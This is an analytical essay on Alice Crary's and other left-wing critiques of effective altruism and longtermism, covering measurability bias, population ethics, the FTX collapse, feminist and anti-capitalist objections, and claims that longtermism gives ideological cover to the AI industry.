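# Alice Crary and the left critics of effective altruism after FTX

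## Crary's argument against effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of giving money or time that do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around 2010. Its followers at first gave mostly to charities that fight poverty in poor countries or reduce the suffering of farm animals. Some practiced "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the salary.

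Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-term future is a moral priority (the weak form) or the overriding one (the strong form). Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought it to a wide audience. Both books discuss existential risk at length. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential.

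In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX, one of the biggest funders of effective altruism (EA), declared bankruptcy, and a year later a jury convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy. The collapse brought EA many new critics, but Alice Crary had been criticizing it before then. She is a moral and social philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York and a visiting fellow at Regent's Park College, Oxford (University College Dublin, 2025).

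Crary's criticism of EA began with complaints from animal activists. In February 2020 she attended an animal law and policy summit in Miami, where sanctuary managers, vegan educators and others said that donors who followed EA's principles had cut their funding, or had used the threat of cuts to push them into programmes that did not fit their missions. Crary (2020) developed this complaint into a philosophical argument in *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk she gave to an Oxford audience that June.

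### The 2021 article

Crary (2021) gave the full version a year later in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*. She combines two objections that others had made into one that she thinks effective altruists cannot answer.

Economists and political theorists had developed the institutional critique, which holds that EA neglects the political and economic structures that produce the suffering it treats. Effective altruists favour randomised trials and quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year of life in perfect health). These tools measure the short-term effects of simple interventions well, but they capture much less of what a campaign to change a country's laws might do over decades. Critics call the result "measurability bias", meaning that funding tends to go to work whose effects the tools can detect, while the structures continue to cause suffering.

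Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated group that rates animal charities. In 2019 nine organisations held one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight, including The Humane League and Compassion in World Farming, worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. The other two, The Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aimed more at changing the food system. The evaluator publicly explained that people slaughter 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat killed in a shelter, yet farm animals get a small fraction of the donations. It also said it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term systemic change.

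The ratings fit the institutional critique but are weak evidence for it. They cover one evaluator in one year, and Crary does not say how many structural groups it examined and passed over. The count is also two out of eight rather than zero, which matters for the stronger claim she goes on to make. An EA Forum post, *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy*, defends the preference for measurement, arguing that charities differ a hundredfold in effectiveness and that intuition is very poor at telling them apart. Crary grants that welfare reforms can lessen the pain of many animals and might hasten the end of factory farming, but she adds that they might also prolong it by affirming the principles on which it runs. Nobody in the exchange has the evidence to settle whether the reforms would hasten its end or prolong it.

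The philosophical critique concerns how people come to know what is valuable. Most of EA is based on consequentialism, the view that right actions are those with the best outcomes. Utilitarianism is the version that measures outcomes by wellbeing. To compare a sick child in one country with a caged hen in another, a utilitarian needs a standpoint that takes both into account and favors neither. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this standpoint "the point of view of the universe". Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired EA's founders, has adopted the phrase.

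Crary denies that anyone can see values from outside every particular point of view. She draws on G.E.M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked at Oxford during and after the Second World War. As Crary reads them, they left room for the idea that values are real features of the world which only a person with the right sensibility can pick out. For instance, a remark can really be humiliating even if a listener who doesn't understand the history between the two speakers would hear only the words. If values are like that, someone who steps back from every particular point of view loses sight of them rather than seeing them more accurately.

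Her use of Bernard Williams follows from this. In the 1970s Williams argued that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity because it asks them to set aside their deepest relationships and projects whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Defenders of EA usually answer that it is self-indulgent to protect one's integrity while others suffer. Crary thinks this is a reasonable enough answer to the usual reading of Williams, but that it doesn't address her own complaint, which is that the detached standpoint "deprives us of the resources we need to recognise what matters morally".

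Crary takes from Foot an argument against the phrase "the most good". Benevolence, which aims at other people's wellbeing, can conflict with justice, which aims at giving people their due. Suppose a woman owes a comfortable friend £1,000 and could send the money to a malaria charity instead. A consequentialist may say that repaying the friend leaves the world a worse place, even if a useful rule about debts excuses it. On Crary's account, if justice requires repayment, then the outcome with repayment is the morally best one, and there is no further scale outside morality on which it is worse.

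Together, the two objections form what Crary calls the composite critique. It concludes that EA's detached method makes it unable to recognise structural injustice, so effective altruists cannot repair the neglect from within. The argument is roughly that actions have meanings, and nobody can understand a practice or an institution without understanding the actions that make it up, so describing a society already takes evaluative judgement. Feminist and anti-racist theorists add that some wrongs are visible only to people who grasp the suffering they cause and the history behind them. On this view, an evaluator who has given up engaged judgement for the sake of neutrality cannot see such wrongs. Crary concludes that simple health interventions dominate EA's lists because they are the only cases where the detached method looks plausible.

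### Can effective altruists count institutions too?

Defenders of EA usually reply to the institutional critique that EA doesn't oppose institutional change. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Brian Berkey (2017) argues that every plausible version of the objection is consistent with EA's core commitments. He allows that effective altruists perhaps ought to spend most of their time and money on political reform, if the evidence suggests that this will do the most good. Knowledge at Wharton, introducing an interview with Berkey, compared the donor to a battlefield doctor, who should surely treat the wounded soldier as well as protest against the war.

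Berkey also points out that effective altruists already fund work on existential risk, which has a small chance of a very large payoff, so they cannot dismiss political reform merely for being improbable. Critics who want to fund improbable reforms, but think it misguided to spend on preventing improbable catastrophes, need a principle that distinguishes the two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws the same comparison in *Review of Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary, and Lori Gruen (eds.)*, which discusses their 2023 essay collection. He thinks reformers and revolutionaries both assign probabilities that are rational given the present evidence, which leaves the choice between them open.

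Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer concede more to the critics. In a 2018 essay on activism, they accept that effective altruism has some measurability bias and say that effective altruists must study how tactics work within and across social movements, with help from history and social theory.

Crary accepts part of this. In 2020 she said such replies hit their mark, and in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* she still calls them valid "to some extent". But she thinks they leave unexamined whether causal effects are the right standard for judging an attempt to change a society's norms. Such attempts belong to politics, which is unpredictable. Unpredictability alone is a weak answer, because organisers who choose between a strike and a lawsuit also guess at what each will bring about, and nobody thinks them confused.

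Crary's argument therefore depends on the other half of her answer, that the evaluator cannot see the injustice to begin with. On a modest reading, this means that people who live under an unjust arrangement know things about it that outsiders miss, and an evaluator who ignores them will make mistakes. That is surely right, and an effective altruist can agree and start listening to them. Pettigrew recommends this in his review, but he doubts that local knowledge reduces the need for evidence of effectiveness, since the causes at work in a society are obscure even to the people it harms.

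Crary makes the stronger claim that the listening would not help, because an evaluator who turned what she heard into one more quantity of wellbeing would leave out the injustice. This claim does block the reply, but it depends on the theory of value that Crary takes from Anscombe, Foot and Murdoch, which most moral philosophers who accept some form of impartial comparison will not grant. Crary knows this, and in 2020 she described the view as "metaphysically and epistemologically heterodox". In 2021 she suggested that ideology helps to explain why abstract conceptions of reason persist in philosophy. That may be true, but explaining why people hold a belief does not settle whether the belief is true.

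EA may also not need the point of view of the universe. Pettigrew notes that a donor who cares far more about her neighbours than about strangers would still often do better, by her own weighting, to buy malaria nets than to support the local community centre, because the benefit to the strangers is so much larger. Crary anticipates something like this objection. She sets aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist and criticises the ideas that EA organisations have actually used. This is a fair way to criticise existing organisations, but it fits badly with the conclusion that no internal reform could help. The two structural groups on the 2019 list raise the same difficulty, because the evaluator did recommend them and Crary would have to explain that as luck. A reader who rejects her theory of value can still accept the institutional critique as a charge of bias that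 better methods might correct.

Crary considers EA's moral theory poor and attributes its success to money. EA uses the language of economic efficiency, encourages people to earn to give, and seldom asks how some donors came to be so rich while others are so poor. Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett the greatest effective altruists in human history. Crary does not doubt the sincerity of individual members, but she calls it "a textbook case of moral corruption" for a movement to profit from an economic order while drawing attention away from the harm that order does. In later remarks, Crary (2024) again argued that EA reinforces the status quo because it rarely recommends social change, and that this partly explains why it attracts funds.

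### From distant people to future people

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published five months after the FTX bankruptcy, Crary (2023) extends the argument from people who are far away to people who do not yet exist. She writes that two claims separate longtermists from other utilitarians. The empirical claim is that humanity has reached a uniquely dangerous and promising moment, at which it may destroy itself or go on to flourish for millions of years. The ethical claim is that an additional person makes the world better, provided that the person's life goes well enough. Longtermists therefore reject what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the sense many people have that it matters how well people live but not how many of them there are.

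If both claims are true and trillions of people could live in the future, then cutting the risk of extinction by a fraction of a percentage point looks like an enormous moral achievement. Crary fears that such a reduction could seem to justify almost anything, including the deaths of millions. She directs this criticism at both weak and strong longtermism.

Crary applies her composite critique here too. She argues that adding up the wellbeing of possible populations requires the detached standpoint, from which relations of justice and injustice are invisible. She calls the famous puzzles of population ethics, the field that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, "self-inflicted injuries" that philosophers should dissolve rather than solve. In her view, whether it is good to create more happy people is an empty question when asked in the abstract, so the longtermists' answer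 is empty too.

For this reason, Crary is dissatisfied with allies who only correct longtermism's calculations. Singer doubts that the present is a uniquely important moment, and recommends helping people out of poverty and into education, which will probably do good whether or not it is. Crary replies that he removes the two claims that make longtermism distinctive but keeps EA, which ignores social structure in the same way. The philosopher Kieran Setiya criticised MacAskill's arithmetic in a 2022 essay, "The New Moral Mathematics". Crary calls it one of the best critiques to date and takes from it the idea of "longtermist moral math", but faults Setiya for treating longtermism as only a set of ideas. She wants it treated as an ideology, meaning ideas that hide or justify harmful social arrangements and succeed partly because they do so. Setiya didn't need to do this to show that the argument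 fails, since finding the mistake is enough, but Crary also wants to know why a failed argument attracts so much money.

The most concrete part of the essay deals with climate change. MacAskill's "best guess" is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Ord writes that thirteen degrees would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds this framing appalling because it ranks the deaths of billions below extinction and makes the deaths that warming already causes, mostly among poor, racialised and Indigenous people, look minor. She also objects that the remedies in the two books, which include clean energy, geoengineering and international emissions agreements, would not change the economic system. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because the action he recommends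 is donating to effective non-profits.

One of Crary's objections does not depend on a particular theory of value. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability that makes other disasters more likely. Crary asks why that should lower its priority. This is a good question on Ord's own terms, because if warming raises the chance of war, part of the risk from war should count as risk from warming. A longtermist could answer that the total risk is still small, or that an extra dollar does more good elsewhere, but would have to do the calculation to show it.

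### The Repugnant Conclusion

Crary (2026) added a more familiar objection in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* and in a lecture that Public Seminar published the same year. She ties longtermists to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing they contain. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Crary's version compares eight billion people who live meaningful, democratic lives on Earth and eventually go extinct peacefully with trillions of posthumans whose lives are barely tolerable. She says longtermists see where their theory leads and "barrel on".

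A simple calculation supports Crary's claim. Eight billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 800 billion, while ten trillion posthumans with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 10 trillion, more than twelve times as much. Crary lets the happy population last for millennia, which would raise its total, but a large enough posthuman population would still exceed it. Anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare therefore has to prefer the posthumans.

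Preventing extinction, however, involves a different comparison, between a future with good lives and no future at all. Preferring the good lives requires only the premise that additional good lives count for something. Theories in population ethics differ on this point. On a critical-level theory, a life adds value only by the amount that its welfare exceeds a threshold, here set at 50. On an average theory, only average welfare matters.

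| Theory | 8 billion lives at 100 | 10 trillion lives at 1 | Effect of 10 billion later lives at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 10 trillion | adds 1 trillion |
| Critical level of 50 | 400 billion | minus 490 trillion | adds 500 billion |
| Average | 100 | 1 | no change |

With a critical level of 50, the trillions of barely tolerable lives count as a disaster, but ten billion later people with good lives are still a large gain. A person can therefore reject Crary's posthuman future and still want to prevent extinction for the sake of future people. This position has drawbacks. It counts a life at 30 as a loss even though that life is worth living, and it ranks more than 400 billion lives at 51 above the eight billion at 100. The weak premise also doesn't establish strong longtermism, because someone may hold that extra lives add less and less value as their number grows.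 But it is enough to make extinction worse than the deaths of the people then alive. Crary's description of longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* is already close to this premise, since she says longtermists welcome an additional person only if that person enjoys "adequate wellbeing".

Crary's deeper reply would be that the weak premise is as empty as the strong one. The dispute would then return to whether values are visible from a detached standpoint, which the Repugnant Conclusion does not help settle. Crary also writes warmly of movements that fight for "a just and livable future", so she plainly thinks that the living have duties towards those who come later. But the essay does not explain what, if anything, would be lost if nobody came later.

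### FTX

In 2012 MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, and advised him to earn to give. Ten years later MacAskill was an adviser to the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's charitable arm. According to *Forbes* figures that Crary cites, the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Roughly $7 million more was to pay for fellowships, prizes and the like at these and other organisations with ties to him. He and four other advisers resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The news site Semafor then reported that effective altruists had been debating Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018.

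Journalists described FTX's collapse as the story of a movement that flattered rich donors and did not ask where their money came from. Crary accepts this account but calls it "desperately incomplete". She writes that the suspected fraud is "a sideshow to the main event". The corruption she has in mind is the use of a bad moral theory to dignify wealth and shield its sources from criticism, and an honest billionaire can take part in that. She had made the same charge against EA in July 2021, sixteen months before FTX fell. Bankman-Fried's conviction is therefore not evidence for her thesis, and stricter vetting of donors would not address her objection, even if it helped prevent another FTX.

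## Feminist, anti-capitalist and critical-theory objections

Crary's 2021 article became a chapter of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), the first book-length critique of EA. She edited the essay collection with Carol J. Adams, a feminist who wrote *The Sexual Politics of Meat*, and Lori Gruen, a philosopher of animal ethics. The contributors include philosophers, a theologian, community activists and people who run animal sanctuaries.

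*The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* is mostly about animal advocacy. Daniel Weltman, reviewing it for philosophy teachers, counts eleven of its seventeen chapters as focused on animal ethics and finds no discussion of EA's aid to people alive today. That is a large gap, since defenders of EA usually cite malaria nets first. Pettigrew, reviewing the book in *Mind* (2023), thinks nearly all its objections apply equally to charities for humans, if they apply at all.

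The editors had largely prepared the book before FTX fell. In June 2020 Crary described her talk as part of a collective project begun at the Miami summit that February. After the bankruptcy, Gruen wrote in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism* that "catastrophic financial hustles" in crypto had started to expose EA's dangers. The chapters are mostly about which activists get grants and who decides.

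### Adams and the ethics of care

Care ethics is a family of feminist theories that start from relationships of dependence rather than impartial principles. Pettigrew takes three of its tenets from the philosopher Stephanie Collins: people should deliberate with sympathy and attention to particulars, have caring attitudes, and act to meet the interests they perceive in others.

Adams argues that EA's ideal donor is the "rational economic man" of economics, who stands apart from everyone and calculates. She thinks this figure carries patriarchal assumptions, because he treats detachment as reason and attachment to a particular individual as a bias to correct. She also describes cases of sexual harassment in the EA community.

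Adams's main example is Peter Singer's mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer paid for her care, and in a 1999 interview he said this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Adams thinks he was right to pay but wrong to disown his reason. In her view, he could have said that he cared about his mother and had a responsibility to help her.

Pettigrew replies that nursing-home care in Britain costs about £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years, which by effective altruists' estimates would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Singer can agree with everything Adams says about his mother and still have to weigh it against those deaths. Elsewhere in the book, Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a companion pig. At Pettigrew's figure of £4,000 (about $5,000) per death prevented, the same money would have prevented about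 120 deaths.

Pettigrew adds that in an unequal world, if rich people mostly know other rich people and each looks after their own circle, their money stays among the rich. This is a serious problem for care ethics as a complete guide to giving, but it doesn't show that Singer should have refused to pay. Pettigrew allows that paying was perhaps permissible. He also concedes that a utilitarian can never promise unreserved care to anyone. This conflict between utilitarianism and care matters because wealthy people face it whenever they spend money.

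Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* argues that effective altruism (EA) and care ethics are largely compatible and may even converge. Liu's *Beyond efficiency* (2025) accepts that Singer's version of EA overlooks personal relationships and proposes combining it with care ethics. By contrast, De la Torre Torres (2026), in *Más allá del bienestar*, draws on feminist and relational ethics to criticize EA's animal work, and asks why people still find animals' suffering acceptable rather than how much they suffer.

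Like Crary, Adams is hostile to the detached standpoint, but her example is closer to Bernard Williams's integrity objection than to Crary's claim that a detached evaluator cannot see injustice. Singer understood what his mother needed but disagreed with Adams about how much it should count.

### Sanbonmatsu and reification

John Sanbonmatsu, a philosopher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, draws on critical theory, a tradition influenced by Marx that studies how a society's ideas help sustain its injustices. His central term is reification, which means treating living beings and the relations between them as things to be counted. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the concept in the 1920s. According to Honneth (2006), Lukács combined ideas from Karl Marx, Max Weber and Georg Simmel to describe a widespread feeling that cold calculation had taken over social relationships,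 work and even people's inner lives.

Sanbonmatsu thinks EA brings market thinking into morality. Markets make unlike things comparable by pricing them, and evaluators make unlike kinds of suffering comparable by working out what each costs to relieve. This leaves out the relation between the sufferer and whoever profits from the suffering. He therefore says effective altruists misidentify the biggest problems as global health, factory farming and existential threats, when capitalist social relations are what make the global poor ill.

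Sanbonmatsu's test case is sweatshops, which MacAskill has defended on the ground that they offer better jobs than workers' alternatives. Sanbonmatsu calls this repugnant and says that utilitarians cannot recognise exploitation as a moral problem. A job can be better than the alternatives and still exploit a worker who takes it only because the alternatives are so bad. Comparing the job with the next-best job will not reveal this, but comparing the factory with the same factory under a strong union might. So whether a calculation misses the exploitation depends partly on which options it compares.

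Counting people does not require regarding them as things. A hospital, for example, counts its patients before it orders beds. Pettigrew says the effective altruists he has met feel strangers' suffering more deeply than most people do, and do not feel their own families' suffering less. He suggests they are trying to take "the view from everywhere" instead of the view from nowhere. This is one person's impression, but Sanbonmatsu's argument depends on the opposite being true of the movement in general.

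Crary and Sanbonmatsu both regard EA as an ideology that hides the causes of suffering. Crary first argues that EA rests on a philosophical mistake about how people come to know values, then uses capitalism to explain why that mistake has succeeded. Sanbonmatsu starts from capitalism and treats the mistake as one of its products. Crary grants that many effective altruists are sincere, while Sanbonmatsu attributes to them "a pervasive bad faith" that hides their own complicity.

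In *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, a favourable review from the left, Dan Boscov-Ellen finds the charge of bad faith plausible. He concludes that nobody should expect EA's leading thinkers to change their minds, and that the book under review is better suited to readers whom the movement might otherwise win over. But those thinkers would keep disagreeing whether they were acting in bad faith or honestly found the arguments weak.

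*Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes EA as a "consequence, form, and facilitator of capitalism" and concludes that this undermines the movement's claim to be more effective than other social movements. Effective altruists would find this version of the anti-capitalist argument harder to dismiss than others, because by their own standards they have to care about effectiveness.

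### De Lima and colonialism in funding

Simone de Lima argues that international animal charities with branches in Brazil increasingly set goals and measures of success from their headquarters abroad, with little understanding of local culture, history or politics. She calls this an "unsuspecting" colonialism. Foreign funding can determine what Brazilian activists work on even if nobody intends to dominate them.

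As a result, De Lima argues, charities run the same campaigns everywhere. They promote meat substitutes through supermarkets and fast-food chains, although many Brazilians outside the cities cannot afford the products or easily reach a shop that sells them. The advertising has favoured blonde, white models. The substitutes may also displace the food traditions of Indigenous communities and the descendants of enslaved people, which are built on beans and vegetables. De Lima also describes workers in the Brazilian meat industry who got frostbite on the job and did not receive proper treatment, a harm that charities have no reason to consider if they count only animals.

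Another chapter, by Andrew deCoriolis and four co-authors, gives a similar example from India, where factory farms have not yet replaced traditional ones. Cage-free campaigns there encourage shoppers to buy eggs from slightly better factory farms, even though they could still buy eggs from hens that roam freely. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, the book's harshest reviewer, calls this by far its most constructive chapter.

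De Lima's charge fits some EA funding better than the rest. Animal Charity Evaluators rated the Brazilian vegetarian society highly in 2019 and now recommends Sinergia Animal, which works in Indonesia, Thailand and six Latin American countries, including Brazil. According to the evaluator's *Sinergia Animal*, the group has secured 169 cage-free commitments and persuaded 195 institutions to serve plant-based meals once a week. Canteen meals may reach people who cannot afford meat substitutes. But cage-free campaigns are the sort de Lima objects to, and the recommendation does not show who chose the group's priorities.

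A related complaint is that effective altruists don't ask people what they want. Pettigrew thinks this has some merit, because effective altruists put much more effort into maximising healthy years of life than into finding out what the recipients would choose. He cites as an exception GiveWell, an EA charity evaluator that long championed GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to very poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda.

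Wyatt Radzin, in a review for Oxford Public Philosophy, separates the book's internal criticisms, that EA fails by its own standards, from its external ones, which reject those standards. Most of de Lima's evidence supports an internal criticism. If meat substitutes don't reach rural Brazilians, an effective altruist has a reason to stop funding them there, and could let Brazilian activists decide what to fund instead. Crary would reply that taking these voices seriously means giving up EA's principles. De Lima's examples do not require that, so her argument is less sweeping than Crary's but easier to act on.

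### Other readings of FTX

Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, published *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about “longtermism”* in Salon in November 2022, the month of FTX's bankruptcy. Torres was mainly surprised that longtermism's first big disaster had not been worse. Torres argues that radical longtermism combines a utopia of almost unlimited value with the belief that ends justify means, and that this combination has repeatedly led to atrocities. Torres knows of no longtermist who calls for an atrocity, but thinks that someone may eventually take longtermism's calculations of value literally.

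The essay borrows an example from Olle Häggström, a writer generally sympathetic to longtermism. The head of the CIA tells the president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, but a nuclear attack that killed everyone in Germany, about 84 million people, would stop him. If the president counts only the eight billion people now alive, the attack would save an expected 8,000 lives, so it would be monstrous. Counting the eighty trillion possible future people MacAskill mentions raises the expected number of lives saved to 80 million, about as many as the attack would kill. With Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> future digital people, the number is 10<sup>52</sup>.

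Longtermists can answer that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. MacAskill, for example, says that working for an oil company to donate the salary can be acceptable, but that nobody should become a concentration camp guard, even to keep a sadist out of the job. This answer works only if the prohibition is absolute. Many philosophers think a prohibition on killing can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and 10<sup>52</sup> lives would be enough for almost any threshold. A longtermist who rejects absolute prohibitions needs some reason not to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations.

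The example is a better argument against taking expected values literally than FTX is against longtermism. Bankman-Fried told *The New Yorker* that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism, and Torres suggests that this commitment may have made fraud seem acceptable to him. But a utilitarian who cared only about malaria could excuse theft in the same way, since every $5,000 taken from a trader might save a child. Torres sees the fraud as a mild example of what longtermism could justify, whereas Crary considers it a side issue. Unlike Crary's critique, Torres's argument gives no reason to object to an honest billionaire who buys malaria nets.

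In 2023 Torres discussed effective altruism (EA) and longtermism with Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, in the magazine's *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*. Their discussion gives FTX less attention. Its collapse wiped out part of the $46.1 billion that donors had committed to EA, but Torres warns that billions remain. Robinson is more interested in what effective altruists ask of individuals. He heard one at a party tell a law student that her plan to work in legal aid was immoral. The effective altruist argued that someone else would take the job anyway, so she should join a Wall Street firm and donate her salary.

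Robinson objects that this reasoning leaves out political movements, because nobody can measure one member's contribution to them. A tax on everyone who works on Wall Street would also raise far more than one lawyer's donations. He says he is a socialist because he is "a lowercase effective altruist", so, unlike Crary, he judges politics by roughly the standard EA professes. Brian Berkey could agree with much of this and ask for evidence that socialism works better.

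In *What We Owe the Past*, published in the journal *Logos*, James Kent and Michael Lazarus, who teach philosophy in Melbourne, use FTX to introduce a critique of MacAskill's whole philosophy. In text messages from March 2022, MacAskill recommended Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk as a partner in buying Twitter, and said that one to three billion dollars "would be easy". Kent and Lazarus think the messages make the politics of his philosophy explicit. In their view, he looks for allies among the powerful because he takes the present distribution of power for granted.

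The phrase "the wrong life" in Kent and Lazarus's subtitle alludes to Theodor Adorno's remark that a wrong life cannot be lived rightly. Adorno, a leading critical theorist, thought that people in a society built on domination cannot make their lives good through private conduct alone. Kent and Lazarus accuse MacAskill of an "administrative morality", which tells individuals where to donate and how to vote without asking whether their society lets them act well. Like Crary, they reject the idea of a neutral observer and call the morality that assumes one ideology. But they want moral philosophy to recover its own history and the struggles of the oppressed, whereas Crary relies more on a theory of how people perceive value.

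Their best evidence comes from MacAskill's chapter on the abolition of slavery. He rejects the historian Eric Williams's thesis that Britain abolished slavery once it was no longer profitable. He cites Robin Blackburn in support, but Blackburn wrote that his own findings are consistent with a strong version of the thesis. MacAskill also celebrates the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay but leaves out Lay's opposition to the values of the market. These are real faults in a book that draws lessons from history. But MacAskill uses Lay to show that agitators can change what a society tolerates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he reduces ethics to personal administration.

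Two other objections to EA don't depend on a critique of capitalism. The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in a 2024 essay for *Wired* that EA's charity evaluators overstate what they know about the benefits of aid and say too little about its harms. In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, Yascha Mounk blames the movement's failures on psychology and on how badly people predict the effects of their actions.

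### How would the critics choose?

Chappell mainly objects that the essay collection describes the harm to activists who lost grants without weighing it against the good the money did elsewhere. If a sanctuary loses $50,000 and the money instead buys malaria nets, the sanctuary's loss is real, but the nets would save ten children's lives at $5,000 per life. In most of the book's examples the money went to other animal charities, so the comparison would be with the animals they helped. The contributors seldom make either comparison. Chappell adds that people who lose a competition for funds would complain even if the funders had chosen well.

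Boscov-Ellen thinks the value of the activists' work is "immediately obvious to the reader", but Weltman disagrees. Brenda Sanders, who promotes veganism in Black communities, argues that outsiders cannot judge her work. Weltman cannot tell from her chapter how effective she thinks it is, so it is unclear whether she rejects EA's standard or thinks she meets it. Weltman himself finds EA's longtermism objectionable in practice, but he faults the book for barely engaging with what effective altruists have written.

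Gruen's chapter comes closer to the underlying disagreement. She quotes MacAskill as saying that the community would probably not focus on an injustice if it could do more good overall by leaving the injustice in place. She takes this to show that EA cannot acknowledge injustice as bad. Chappell replies that something can be bad without taking priority over everything else. He is right about the logic, but a critic can still hold that justice should sometimes come first. The critic would then have to say when, because a donor who cannot fight every injustice needs a way to choose among them.

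The proposals narrow the choice without settling it. The collection's plainest advice to donors is to find a well-run project that fits their priorities and has a good chance of success, which doesn't help donors who are unsure what their priorities should be. *Solidarity Over Charity* recommends mutual aid, in which members of a community meet one another's needs, but this reaches distant strangers only if the donor counts them as part of her community. Robinson would solve the problems facing the next few generations and let those generations deal with the far future, which works only for dangers that can wait. Gary Francione, in *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, dismisses most of the essays as complaints about funding. He wants advocates to treat veganism as a moral minimum and spread it through cheap local education, which is a clear rule only for people who already accept his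 view of animals.

Matthew Halteman's chapter comes closest to proposing a method. He asks funders to diversify their giving, with more for Black vegans, universities and religious communities and some money kept for long shots. He counts future disadvantaged people as well as present ones. Pettigrew thinks effective altruists should also study evidence from liberation movements, which imagine alternatives that effective altruists tend to overlook. Some movements try out these alternatives by building communes or off-grid settlements, although the evidence is limited because the settlements still depend on the economy around them.

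## Longtermism as an ideology of the AI industry

*The Good It Promises* mostly objects to how effective altruists give money away. Crary's recent work is about where longtermism's money comes from and who benefits from its ideas. She presented the argument in a Dublin lecture in October 2025. The abstract, the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention*, says longtermists became "complicit in serious harms" by boosting the hype around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intellectual abilities in all or most domains. She gave further versions at the Oxford Union, the New School and Delft in March and April 2026. According to Crary's *Publications* page, the full article, "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI", came out in the journal *Philosophy* in early 2026. She adapted the New School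 lecture from it.

Crary argues that longtermism grew out of a 1990s Californian subculture and that people who made fortunes in technology then funded its institutes. In return, she says, it lets AI companies present building AGI as philanthropy, which excuses the harm they do now.

### Which came first?

The subculture was transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technologies such as genetic engineering and AI to overcome ageing, disease and other human limits. In the 1990s Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student, joined an email list run by the Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists. Crary writes in Public Seminar that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and began recasting its ideas for analytic philosophers. His 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" argued that utilitarians' top priority should be to reduce risks to humanity's expansion into space. In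 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and by 2006 Toby Ord was collaborating with him. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" only in 2017. Crary points out that neither Ord's book nor MacAskill's mentions transhumanism.

Crary has reversed her view of how longtermism relates to EA. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* called longtermism "an outgrowth" of EA, and her Dublin abstract still introduced longtermists as "effective altruists focused on the long-term future". By March 2026 she was calling longtermism "the parent, not the child of EA". She credited this idea to Mollie Gleiberman, who published two working papers on EA in April 2023 as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp.

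*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that EA has always had a public version, about global poverty, and a core version, about AI and existential risk, and that vague phrases like "doing good" cover both. Gleiberman spent four years reading EA's forums and websites without taking part, collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three community forums. In 2012, the year she gives for EA's formal launch, MacAskill wrote that newcomers usually start with poverty or animals and then "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by the arguments" about existential risk. This is good evidence against the common story that EA suddenly turned to AI around 2022.

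In her other paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), Gleiberman goes further and calls EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her most striking document is a 2002 fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on superhuman AI. In it, the institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The institute was using EA's reasoning to raise money for AI work seven years before Ord and MacAskill started their first organisation.

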